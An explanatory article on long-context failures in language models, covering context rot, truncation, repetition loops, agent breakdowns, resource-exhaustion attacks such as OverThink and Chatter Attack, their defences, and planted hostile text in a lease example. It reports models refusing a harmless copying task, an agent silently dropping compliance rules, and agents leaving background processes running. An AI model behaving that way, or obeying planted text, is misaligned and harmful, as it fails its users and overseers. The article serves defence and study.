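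Some outputs contained words that were not in the input. In the Gemini family, this typically began at about 500 to 750 words. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to copy 10,000 words, nearly all of them "orange", part of its output looked like the web address of a news story about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California. Qwen3-8B produced random text starting at about 5,000 words. In one case, it was supposed to copy "golden" but instead wrote repeatedly, in grammatical sentences, that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

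Claude Opus 4 made no attempt at the task in 2.89% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 2.55%, and Qwen3-8B in 4.21%. The GPT-4.1 refusals usually began at around 2,500 words. Claude Opus 4's replies sometimes cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted text, and sometimes treated the odd word as a mistake it should not copy. Chroma left these cases out of the accuracy scores. It excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo altogether because a content filter blocked 60.29% of its outputs.

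A text of 5,000 words fills only a small part of a modern context window, so models can write nonsense when the input is well below the supported length. But few real documents repeat a word thousands of times, and the tests used models from mid-2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would write nonsense about an ordinary document such as a lease.

### At the window's limit

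When a request is too long for the context window, the service can reject it with an error message, so the user knows that something went wrong. The software vendor Unblocked uses this visibility to distinguish running out of context from context rot, which happens while the window still has room and every token is present. The distinction holds for errors but is less reliable for truncation, where the application removes part of the text and sends the rest, possibly without telling the user.

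Truncation removes text before the model receives the input. Batitskaia (2026) explains in *A model remembers nothing* that a model has no memory of earlier turns, so each request has to include the conversation so far. A programmer can even insert replies that the model never wrote, and it will continue as if they were its own. If an application cuts the last 40 pages of the lease, the model has no other record of them. It may reply that the landlord pays for flood damage, which is a correct reading of the first 160 pages. To the manager, this looks the same as a confused answer from a model that received all 200 pages.

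When a conversation outgrows the context window, many chat applications remove the oldest messages first, so a lease pasted at the start may disappear while later messages about it remain. A reply can also stop mid-sentence, because the input and output share the window. With a window of 200,000 tokens, an input of 199,000 leaves only 1,000 for the answer, including any reasoning the model writes first.

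The rules at the start of a session can disappear in the same way. *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that checks company data for several days. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or a code editor. After the agent has read thousands of records, its governance rules no longer fit in the window, and it continues without them and raises no alert. Anand doesn't report how often this happens. An application can prevent it by resending the rules with every request. It is harder to prevent a model from neglecting a rule that is still in its input. Chroma saw a mild form of this when Claude Opus 4, instructed to output only the copied text, first added a remark about the odd word.

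Instead of cutting the session history, an application can have the model summarise it and then replace the history with the summary, which developers call compaction. In *Don't trust large context windows*, the developer Garrit (2026) points out that coding agents such as Claude Code do this at the end of a long session, when the model is already working with more text than it handles well. Garrit prefers to start a new session with a specification written by hand.

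Any mistake in a summary is also hard to undo. Once the original text is gone, the model has only the summary, so later answers will be consistent with any missing exception or wrong figure in it. Summarising earlier reduces Garrit's problem but discards detail more often.

### Beyond the trained length

Attention compares tokens by their content, so a model needs another signal to tell which token came first. Many models provide it by grouping the numbers in each key and query into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The relevance score for two tokens then depends on the difference between their angles, which reflects the distance between them. The pairs rotate at different rates, with faster ones capturing small distances and slower ones capturing large distances.

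The slow pairs cause trouble in long inputs because their angles can differ between tokens by more than they ever did in training. In a common design with 128 numbers per head, the slowest pair turns by about 0.0066 degrees per token. In training texts of up to 4,096 tokens, its angle differs by at most 27 degrees between any two tokens. In an input of 32,768 tokens, the difference can reach 217 degrees.

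The resulting attention scores can be far too high for irrelevant tokens, and each layer then passes on a blend of information unlike anything that later layers received in training. The model's prediction for the next token is then badly wrong. The server adds that token to the sequence, the model bases its next prediction on it, and within a few sentences the output may consist of fragments and stray symbols. Faults in serving software can produce similar gibberish, so gibberish alone doesn't prove that an input was too long.

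In 2023, Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta proposed a remedy called position interpolation, which scales down the positions of a long input to fit the range used in the model's training. Going from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 requires dividing every position by eight, which brings the largest angle back to 27 degrees. Neighbouring tokens then differ by only an eighth of the usual angle, which makes them harder to tell apart, so the model needs brief further training to adjust.

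Later methods stretch the slow pairs and leave the fast ones mostly unchanged. Chroma used one of these methods, YaRN, to extend the Qwen models it tested from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. A model's supported length may therefore be several times the length of most texts in its training, and the boundary between inputs within and beyond its range is less sharp than the advertised limit suggests.

Also in 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described another way for output to collapse. A head's attention shares must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its attention somewhere. Models learn to put much of it on the first few tokens, whatever those are, and the researchers named these tokens attention sinks. If an operator tries to extend a very long conversation by deleting the oldest entries from the KV cache, the sinks are deleted too, their share of attention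 shifts to other tokens, and the text quickly degenerates. Xiao and colleagues found that keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent ones was enough to keep the output fluent. The model can then write fluently for hours, but it still has no access to the deleted part of the conversation.

Most users of commercial services will never see either collapse, because the services reject inputs that exceed the context window. People who run open models on their own machines can set a longer limit than the model supports, and may see both.

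### How a loop sustains itself

Repetition can begin well within the context length a model was trained on, and it then becomes hard to stop. The model's output becomes part of its input, so after writing a sentence three times, the model is continuing a text that contains that sentence three times. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how this sustains the repetition. Attention heads called induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and make whatever followed them more likely to come next. In ordinary text, this helps the model complete a name it has already used. In a repeated passage, every earlier copy points to the same next token, and later layers strengthen the signal.

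The survey cites Xu and colleagues (2022), who found that once a model starts repeating text, the probability that it will continue to do so rises quickly. It also cites Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who interpreted repetition as a fallback for when no continuation looks likely, because repeating the previous text is then the safest prediction. A long input that the model cannot make sense of could create this uncertainty.

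Temperature strongly affects whether a loop continues. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to repeating a phrase once more and 40% to moving on. At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the most likely token, so the loop never ends. At a temperature of one, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the chance of ten more repeats in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If repetition has already raised the 60% to 99%, the chance of ten more is about 90%, so randomness is most effective at breaking a loop early on.

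Roig found this pattern in practice. Almost no replies ran to the output limit at 32,000 tokens, except in a few small models, but more did at 128,000 and 200,000. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate at 128,000 tokens, with 14.1% of replies running to the limit at temperature 0 and 2.1% at temperature 1. For Qwen3 Next at 200,000 tokens, the figures were 4.8% and 1.8%. Roig counts all these replies as infinite loops, but the test recorded only that the output hit the limit, so some may have been long answers without repetition.

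Small rates add up in a busy service. GLM 4.7 had a rate of 0.29% at 128,000 tokens and a temperature of zero. Roig calculates that this would produce about 640 failed replies a month with 1,000 users asking ten questions a day. Operators often choose a temperature of zero because they want consistent, factual answers, and it did give the best accuracy in 60% of Roig's comparisons, usually by a couple of points. A loop also keeps the server busy until the output limit, and attackers have tried to provoke loops for that reason.

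### Long agent sessions

In an agent session, each step adds to the input, which accumulates search results, error messages and the model's own notes. An early mistake stays there unless something removes it. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) recounts an example from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model played Pokémon. In the original 1996 game, a guard lets the player pass in exchange for lemonade, which a 2004 remake changed to tea. The model repeatedly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. Breunig calls this context poisoning. The individual steps could look sensible, since searching for the tea follows from a note that the tea is necessary.

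A small decline also matters more when each step depends on the last. Unblocked calculates that an agent that gets each step right 85% of the time will complete ten dependent steps without an error about 20% of the time (0.85^10). This assumes the agent never notices and repairs a mistake, but many agents do, so the real figure should be higher.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, examined how search agents end their work. They tested four open models with context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and allowed up to 100 turns per question. Another model classified each ending and agreed with human experts on 98.7% of a sample of 300. The results below are percentages for BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require extensive web searching.

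| How the search ended | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5.0 | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 35.0 | 33.8 | 44.6 | 36.0 |
| Wrong answer, no doubts in the reasoning | 11.6 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Wrong answer, doubts in the reasoning | 33.6 | 19.6 | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| No clear answer, agent stopped searching | 19.8 | 38.6 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| No answer, window or turn limit reached | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

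In most failures, the agent stopped early, either without an answer or with one that its own reasoning did not support. In the third row, the doubts appear in the reasoning, so a user who sees only the final answer may take it for a confident one. On xbench-DeepSearch, another set of search questions, however, wrong answers without doubts made up 23% to 27% of all runs and outnumbered the inconclusive endings in every model.

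Confident errors were more common in short runs, and inconclusive endings became more common as runs got longer. Hard questions lead to long searches, so this pattern could appear even if length did no harm. Xia and colleagues therefore looked at questions that a model usually got right. When it failed on one of these, it still often ended inconclusively, particularly on BrowseComp. They also found that runs with more failed attempts in their history were more likely to end inconclusively than other runs of similar length, and that longer runs were more likely to do so than shorter runs with a similar share of failed attempts.

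Telling the agent to keep searching barely changed Qwen3.5's rate of inconclusive endings on BrowseComp, which went from 53.4% to 53.0%. Summarising the history whenever it reached 32,000 tokens cut the rate to 2.4% and raised accuracy from 35.0% to 46.6%. This is the best evidence that the accumulated text was part of the problem, because the instruction to keep searching left that text in place.

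With summarising, the average number of tool calls rose from 22 to 58, and 38% of runs ended without any answer, whereas none had before. Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from the extra searching. Changing the threshold mainly affected how the agent failed. When the researchers summarised at 64,000 tokens instead, inconclusive endings rose to 20.2% and runs without an answer fell to 16.0%, but accuracy hardly changed, at 45.0%.

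Incoherence is also linked to length in coding agents, and the cause is also unclear. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) analyses 914 runs in which an agent reached the code that needed fixing but failed to fix it. In the longest quarter of these runs, 63.7% of the failures were incoherent, compared with 21.7% in the shortest quarter. Nearly all of the difference came from runs in which the agent thrashed, making one confused attempt after another. Repeated attempts make a run longer, so the thrashing may have caused the length. Another kind of incoherent failure, in which the agent spoiled a nearly correct fix, stayed at 10% to 11% regardless of run length.

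### Does a full window predict failure?

The fullness of the window is therefore a poor predictor of failure. No BrowseComp run in the study by Xia and colleagues ended because the window was full. In Roig's tests, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 68.3% at 32,000 tokens to 46.1% at 200,000, even though the longest inputs filled only 2% of its advertised 10-million-token window.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. A typical breakdown began when an agent misjudged its situation, for instance by believing that an order had arrived early. The agent then pursued something irrelevant or abandoned the business. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model in the test, had runs like this. The paper reports that breakdowns were not directly related to the context window filling up, because performance usually stalled well after the agent's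 memory was full. This rules out the moment of filling as the trigger, but length may still have played a part. By the time performance stalled, the agent had been working for some time with a full memory and without its oldest records, and either could have contributed to the mistake.

A few models do seem to be affected by how full their context window is. GLM-4.7 has a window of about 200,000 tokens. In Roig's test it lost only 3 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then another 26 by 200,000, while its fabrication rate rose from 10.5% to 46.7%. An operator who tested it only up to 128,000 tokens would have missed this decline.

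## How deliberate overload exhausts an AI service

An attacker can exhaust a language model service's resources without making its answers worse. Those resources are computation, accelerator memory and machine time, all of which are limited and cost money. Long inputs mainly use computation and memory, while long outputs mainly use time and also occupy memory while being generated.

### What one request uses

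The model in the lease example needs about 328 kilobytes of KV cache for each token, or about 43 gigabytes for the whole lease. A 2,000-token request needs about 0.66 gigabytes, so the lease uses as much memory as about 65 requests of that size.

Suppose the operator runs this model on eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the model's parameters fill 140 of the 640 gigabytes. The other 500 can hold the caches of about 760 short requests or 11 long ones. With 11 long requests running, there is room for only about 40 short ones, and any others have to wait.

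Load also depends on how long each request takes. The average number of requests in progress equals the number arriving per minute times the minutes each one takes. If ten requests arrive per minute and each takes six seconds, one is in progress on average. If each takes four minutes, forty are in progress, although the operator still counts ten arrivals a minute.

Each token of output adds to the cache, so an answer's total memory use, measured as memory multiplied by time, rises faster than its length. Suppose a server writes 50 tokens a second in response to a 1,000-token question. A 500-token answer takes 10 seconds, during which the cache averages 0.4 gigabytes. A 30,000-token answer takes ten minutes, and the cache averages about 5 gigabytes. The second answer is 60 times as long, but its total memory use is about 770 times as high.

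Researchers compare attacks by their amplification factor, which is the resource use of an attack request divided by that of a normal request for the same task. They usually measure resource use in output tokens, which in this example would give a factor of 60 but leave out most of the memory use.

Who pays for the tokens depends on the contract. Developers whose programs send requests to a model through an interface called an API usually pay for each token. The research group Epoch AI calculates that, at Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5, a request with 100,000 tokens of cached context, 1,000 new tokens and a 1,000-token answer costs about 8 cents, including 5 cents for the context and 2.5 cents for the answer. An output token costs 50 times as much as a cached input token. People who use a chat application often pay a flat fee or nothing, so the company that runs the application pays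 for long answers.

### How the wait grows with input length

Some models skip most of the attention comparisons that make long inputs take so much computation, but companies rarely publish which design they use. To detect the difference from outside, Epoch sent texts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, with reasoning switched off, and timed the wait for the first word. Prefill should account for much of the wait at these lengths.

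The table gives the extra wait from adding 10,000 tokens to an input, and the total wait at 850,000 tokens according to Epoch's fitted curves.

| Model | Extra wait at 100,000 tokens | Extra wait at 1 million tokens | Total wait at 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.071 s | 0.216 s | 11.2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.136 s | 0.324 s | 18.0 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.129 s | 0.129 s | 11.5 s |
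| Claude Opus 5 | 0.218 s | 0.218 s | 20.1 s |

The extra wait tripled for Terra and stayed constant for Sonnet, whose measurements fit a straight line well. The Opus measurements were too noisy to rule out a curve. Epoch infers that comparing every pair of tokens makes up much less of the work in the Claude models.

The total waits are still similar, because Terra starts out faster and Sonnet only catches up near the end of the range. The difference would matter far more with longer context windows. If the same curves held at 10 million tokens, another 10,000 would add 1.66 seconds for Terra and still 0.129 for Sonnet. OpenAI's later GPT-6.1 Sol has a flatter curve than GPT-6 Sol. Its wait is shorter at 850,000 tokens (15.1 seconds instead of 17.4) but longer at 50,000. All these times include network delays and queues, so they are only a rough guide to what the companies spend.

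Even the longest inputs in this study delayed the first word by only about 20 seconds, whereas a long output can occupy a server for many minutes. An operator can also count an input's tokens and reject it before running the model. This helps explain why most recent attacks try to lengthen the output.

### From hash tables to reasoning models

The idea is older than language models. In 2003, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described algorithmic complexity attacks, in which the attacker sends a program the inputs it handles most slowly. A hash table, for example, spreads its entries over many slots so that the program can find any of them in about one step. If an attacker chooses entries that all fall into the same slot, the program must search through them one by one. A small amount of traffic can then keep a machine fully occupied.

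Many neural networks do the same arithmetic for every input of a given size. But engineers have added shortcuts that save work on easy inputs, and an attacker can make a network do more work by defeating them. Zhang and colleagues trace the research back to Sloth (2020), an attack on image classifiers that can stop early when their confidence is high. Its inputs forced the classifiers to run every stage. "Sponge examples" (2021) made networks use more energy by disrupting hardware optimizations. Later attacks on translation programs delayed the token that ends a sentence, so translations ran to the maximum length. Today's language models also use such a token to end their output, so they have the same weakness.

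In their survey, Zhang and colleagues divide the resulting excess into two types. In overthinking, the output stays on the task and ends normally, but much of it is useless. In unbounded drift, the task and the normal stopping process no longer control the output, and the model may repeat itself or keep extending its own text. Length alone does not decide the type. If a case has features of both, they classify it by whatever mainly keeps the output going.

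Two of the attacks below are clear cases of overthinking. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) and *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) give a model pointless extra work, and the model then answers the question and stops. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tries to cause unbounded drift by keeping models from ending their output.

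The attack in *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues list it under overthinking, but *ThinkTrap* describes output that can go on indefinitely, repeating the same ideas in different words. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model treat its own reasoning as unreliable. The model solves the same problem repeatedly, which looks like overthinking, but many runs reach the output limit without an answer.

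### Why the multipliers differ

The table shows a prominent result for each of four of these attacks. ThinkTrap has no comparable multiplier because Li and colleagues mainly measured whether outputs reached a fixed limit and how the attack affected a server.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Model | Tokens, normal and attacked | Multiplier | Accuracy, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
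| OverThink | Control of a text that the application fetches | o1 | 160 and 7,440 | 46 | 100% and 100% |
| ExtendAttack | Access to the API | o3 | 769 and 2,153 | 2.8 | 97.6% and 97.6% |
| Over-generation benchmark | Many queries | Phi-3 mini | 2,687 and 11,061 | 4.1 | Not measured |
| Chatter Attack, limited access | Many queries | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 424 and 7,847 | 18.5 | 99.4% and 67.6% |
| Chatter Attack, full access | The model's parameters | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 424 and 13,346 | 31.5 | 99.4% and 70.4% |

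In OverThink, the attacker changes a web page or code repository that an application later fetches to answer an ordinary user's question. The attacker needs no contact with the application when it fetches the content. The multiplier of 46 comes from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On FreshQA, which asks about facts in the news and on Wikipedia, o1's reasoning tokens rose from 570 to 7,150, a multiplier of 13, and its accuracy rose from 91% to 95%.

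The attack was hardly stronger on SQuAD than on FreshQA. Across all five question sets in that comparison, o1 wrote between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack. The attack added roughly the same number of tokens each time, and SQuAD has the largest multiplier because its questions normally need so little reasoning. An operator estimating a bill therefore needs the number of added tokens as well as the multiplier.

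Kumar and colleagues also tested coding agents. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 4.3 times in Codex and 2.8 times in Claude Code, and by 12.7 times in OpenCode running the open model Kimi K2.6. (The abstract gives a maximum of 17, which does not appear in the results table.) Claude Code's other output also grew, from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500 in the worst case. The programs still passed all their tests, so developers hit by this denial-of-wallet attack would have had working code and a larger bill.

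Manu and colleagues use a different measure, the over-generation factor (OGF), which is the number of output tokens divided by the size of the context window. Phi-3 mini has a window of about 4,000 tokens. Its average OGF was 0.66 without an attack and 2.70 with one, and 46% of the attacked runs reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without ending. An OGF above 1 means the model has written more than its window can hold, so it may also have reached a length at which its output breaks down.

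The OGF is less suitable for comparing costs. Under attack, outputs became 4.1 times as long as normal for Phi-3 mini and 5.6 times as long for Llama-2 7B, although Phi-3 has the higher OGF. The outputs of Llama-2 13B Chat, the largest of the four models, also became 5.6 times as long, from 369 tokens to 2,055. Its OGF under attack was only 0.50 and no run reached the limit, which makes it look resistant. For a model with a million-token window, the 11,061 tokens that Phi-3 wrote would give an OGF of 0.01. The benchmark used only small open models with short windows, so it provides little evidence about current commercial ones.

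Chatter Attack's factor of 31.5 is also a best case. It comes from a small model solving grade-school maths problems, and the attacker needs access to the model's parameters. With the same access, the attack lengthened the answers of a larger model, QwQ-32B, by a factor of 3.3 on the same problems. The version with limited access increased the output of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, from 240 tokens to 2,860 on these problems, a factor of 12. On three harder benchmarks, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro's normal outputs were already long, the factor was between 2.6 and 3.2.

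### ExtendAttack: higher cost, unchanged accuracy

Zhu and colleagues needed only API access to run ExtendAttack, which adds tedious work that the model has to do before it can understand a request, without changing what the request means. They tested it on two sets of programming problems and on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition for high school students. The table gives the results for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models from 2025.

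| Test | Output tokens, normal and attacked | Seconds, normal and attacked | Accuracy, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 769 and 2,153 | 17 and 36 | 97.6% and 97.6% |
| BigCodeBench (code using libraries) | 1,590 and 3,355 | 37 and 69 | 62.7% and 66.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,571 and 11,798 | 377 and 451 | 90.8% and 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 9,992 and 13,630 | 329 and 491 | 83.3% and 87.5% |

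HumanEval has 164 problems, so 97.6% means o3 solved 160 of them with or without the attack. In the other rows, some scores rise and others fall, but the changes are small relative to the number of answers. The drop on AIME 2024, for example, is 5 answers out of 120.

o3's HumanEval answers took twice as long and used 2.8 times as many tokens, but an operator who monitored only the quality of its code would have noticed nothing. Length degradation can have the opposite effect. In Roig's 200,000-token test, GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to most of the trap questions, but nearly all of its replies ended normally, and token counts would not have revealed the errors. An operator has to measure accuracy separately from response time and token use, because either can get worse while the other stays the same.

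A model under this kind of attack stays accurate only if it can finish its answer within the output limit. o3 completed the extra work, answered the question and stopped. In Chatter Attack, the 7B model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, which Miao and colleagues attribute mainly to outputs that reached the limit before giving a final answer. On a harder set of maths problems, it fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. An attack that makes outputs long enough therefore reduces accuracy as well, and a stricter limit makes this happen sooner.

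An attacker who sends these requests through an account billed by the token pays for the extra tokens. To run up someone else's bill, the attacker needs free access, a flat-rate subscription, stolen login details, or a document that other people's applications will read. Zhu and colleagues say that ExtendAttack would also work through planted documents, but their results come from altered requests sent directly to the models.

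Miao and colleagues also ran OverThink on the same problems, where it did much worse than Kumar and colleagues had reported. o3's HumanEval answers grew only from 769 tokens to 951. On BigCodeBench, the accuracy of the open model QwQ-32B fell from 63.3% to 15.3%, which users would notice at once. The test was hard for OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues designed for applications that retrieve documents. In Kumar and colleagues' own comparison, three rival methods barely lengthened o1's reasoning, or shortened it, and lowered its accuracy. Miao and colleagues also found every rival weaker than their own attack. These rankings are not very reliable, because the inventors of an attack chose the tasks in each comparison.

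### Effects on a shared server

Li and colleagues tested what such requests do to other users. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a private server with four older consumer graphics cards and sent it ten attack requests a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow. Each request kept the server busy for about four minutes.

The requests piled up much as calculated above. The wait grew steadily until about the 40th request, when some of the early ones began to finish, and then grew more slowly. At the start, each card used no more than 4 gigabytes of memory. After 80 requests, the busiest card was using 8, mostly for KV caches. The server then ran out of memory, and many requests failed. Li and colleagues report that throughput on their servers fell to as little as 1% of normal.

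These figures do not apply to a large commercial provider, where ten requests a minute would be a tiny part of the traffic. An organisation that runs a model on its own few machines is more vulnerable. Li and colleagues used commercial services only to check that they could obtain long outputs, and did not try to overload them. In their examples, finding a request that made a model write more than 4,000 tokens cost between 2 and 44 cents. Most of these requests did not work on unrelated models, so an attacker would have to search again for each target.

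Miao and colleagues ran a gentler test, with a 7B model receiving 20 requests a minute. When one request in ten was an attack, the writing speed fell from about 80 tokens a second to below 60. The wait for the first token doubled or tripled, but it normally took only about 22 milliseconds, so no user would notice. The attack slowed the server but was far from exhausting it. In a related test of defences, KV cache use rose from 0.1% to 17.3% of the available memory.

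### Exhaustion without an attacker

Services can run short of the same resources without an attack, as when a surge of new users disrupted DeepSeek in January 2025. Reasoning models also overthink without an attacker causing it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which these models wrote long, repetitive reasoning about the sum 2 + 3.

An agent can use far more tokens than a single answer does, because it usually resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent processes about 10 million input tokens in its first 100 steps and 160 million in its first 400, so four times as many steps use 16 times as many tokens. At the Opus 5 price of 50 cents per million cached input tokens, the history costs about $5 after 100 steps and $80 after 400.

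Those figures assume that the cache still holds the history at each step. Writing tokens to a cache that lasts five minutes costs $6.25 per million. If an agent waited more than five minutes between steps, and the service had to store the whole history again each time, 400 steps would cost about $1,000. An agent that keeps retrying a broken web page can cost that much without anyone intending it, and each of its requests may look normal.

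Improving a model's answers can also increase the load. When Xia and colleagues summarised their search agents' interaction histories, accuracy rose, but the number of tool calls more than doubled. Summaries reduce the computation needed for each step, so the total could rise or fall.

Zhang and colleagues point out that agents with direct access to an operating system may start background processes without a clear condition for stopping them. Such a process can keep using a server long after the agent has finished its task, and a limit on the model's tokens would not stop it.

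### What the defences cost people with long inputs

Miao and colleagues compared several defences against the version of Chatter Attack that needs only limited access, using their simulated service. The table shows the average number of requests in progress, the wait for the first token in milliseconds, and the writing speed in tokens per second.

| Setting | Requests in progress | Wait | Speed |
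|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Limit on output tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Limit on requests per user | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Spending cap, attacker with one account | 13.2 | 33.3 | 64.5 |
| Spending cap, attacker with several accounts | 15.6 | 53.8 | 45.8 |
| Priority for some requests | 15.6 | 27.0 | 56.3 |
| Early termination by the server | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |
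| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |

The output limit worked best overall, but Li and colleagues had less success with one on their graphics cards. A limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and 256 was still too high. The service stayed stable only at 128 tokens, which is too short for most uses. A limit that is adequate on a large service may therefore do little on a small one.

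An output limit can worsen the answer the property manager gets about her lease, even though that answer is short, because long inputs often call for long reasoning. On Jain and Velingker's word lists, GPT-5.4 did much better with a higher output limit. If she asks the model to copy out every clause about water before answering, that uses output tokens too. An operator who bases the limit on ordinary chats may make answers about long documents worse.

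A limit on input tokens affects her more directly. If the service accepts at most 100,000 tokens, she has to split the lease, and the repair clause and the flood exception may end up in different requests. The limit caps the memory and prefill time an input can use, but it doesn't stop a short request from producing a very long output.

Request limits barely helped in the comparison, because the attack requests arrived no faster than ordinary ones. A token quota tracks computation more closely, but it restricts people who work with long documents. A daily allowance of a million tokens covers a thousand questions of 1,000 tokens each, but only seven submissions of the 130,000-token lease. Since each follow-up question sends the lease again, the manager could use up her allowance in one conversation. The operator can ease this by counting cached tokens at a lower rate, in line with their lower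 price.

Spending caps limit the damage from denial of wallet, whether the cause is an attacker or a runaway agent. They are weaker against an attacker with several accounts, as the table shows. If a planted document causes the extra work, that work counts toward the victim's own cap. Once the account reaches the cap, its honest users lose access, so the denial-of-wallet attack becomes a denial-of-service attack. A separate cap for each task would limit the loss to that task, but the operator would have to set it high enough to allow long documents.

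The operator can also try to recognise attacks. Zhu and colleagues argue that filters for harmful content are unlikely to catch them because the requests ask for nothing harmful. Miao and colleagues monitored finished outputs for excessive reasoning and suspended the accounts responsible. This reduced the load about as much as the output limit did, even though the monitor missed up to 65.6% of the attacks and caught the others only after the server had done the work. Early termination was worse than no defence because, according to Miao and colleagues, later attack requests took up the capacity it freed.

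Li and colleagues had the most success with scheduling. Their scheduler let the model generate a fixed number of tokens for each request, such as 1,024, and then sent the request to the back of the queue. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators. The scheduler kept the service running against a single attacker, whereas a detector for repeated phrases failed after several dozen attack requests. Several attackers at once could still fill the queue, and honest users who needed long outputs faced frequent interruptions.

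The researchers did not measure how this scheduler handles long inputs, but the memory example suggests they would be a problem. Each time the server pauses a request about the lease, it has to keep the 43-gigabyte cache in accelerator memory, copy it elsewhere, or reprocess the lease later. If it can copy 25 gigabytes a second, moving the cache out and back takes about 3.4 seconds. An answer of 5,000 tokens, including reasoning, would be paused four times, adding about 14 seconds. Keeping the cache in place avoids this delay but frees no memory for other requests.

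Price can also discourage heavy use. OpenAI charges twice the normal input price and one and a half times the normal output price for GPT-5.6 requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length. At OpenAI, a 280,000-token document costs about twice as much to send as a 270,000-token one, whether or not the sender means to overload the service. Codex avoids the surcharge by default by condensing a session's history before it reaches that length, which risks losing a detail the user needs later.

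## How hostile text in a long input spoils the answers

The attacks on cost mostly left the answers correct. An attacker can also plant text that makes the answers wrong without slowing the service or raising its cost.

### Routes into the input

The attacker has to put text where the model will read it. Many applications search a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question, and anyone who can edit the collection can plant text that the application may pass to the model. Outsiders can also publish web pages or add files to shared folders, and they often write the emails, support tickets and code comments that agents receive as tool results.

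Suppose the tenant in the lease example can add files to the folder that the manager's model reads. Under the flood exception the tenant pays for the damage, but the tenant wants the model to say that the landlord pays. The tenant can bury the exception under hundreds of pages of old inspection reports, add competing text such as a genuine lease for a different building where the landlord does pay, or contradict the exception with a forged amendment that shifts the cost to the landlord. Only the forgery contains a false statement, so checking each document for accuracy would not catch the reports or the other lease.

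Retrieval gives some protection against burying because it leaves out most text unrelated to the question. But it tends to select competing and contradictory text, which resembles the question. Burying is easier when the application gives the model whole files or complete tool results.

### The difference from prompt injection

In prompt injection, the planted text gives the model new instructions, for example to recommend a certain contractor or send a file. The attack works if the model obeys. The tenant's additions contain no instructions. The model still does what the manager asked, but the additions cause it to get the answer wrong.

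The two therefore need different defences. A model that never obeyed instructions in documents would be immune to prompt injection but could still accept the forged amendment as true, because the manager wants it to take facts from documents. A filter that looks for commands would also miss the amendment, because it contains none. The two can overlap, though. If the amendment includes a statement that it replaces all earlier terms, that statement is both a claim about the contract and an instruction about which text to follow.

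*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, describes their failures as a mix of problems, including vulnerability to attack, fragile retrieval, and conflicts between documents and what the model learned in training. The forged amendment could spoil the answer even if retrieval worked perfectly.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Much of this research goes back to short maths problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 grade-school problems, each only a few sentences long, that models of the time could usually solve. They used templates to write one irrelevant sentence for each problem and inserted it before the question. In one problem, which asked for Jessica's age, the added sentence compared her age with that of another character's father twenty years earlier.

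With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with irrelevant text added. It solved every tested version of only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentences were on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when they were unrelated. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

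These models are long out of date, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that later models were still sensitive to irrelevant material in synthetic maths problems. Training on strongly distracting examples made models more accurate, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

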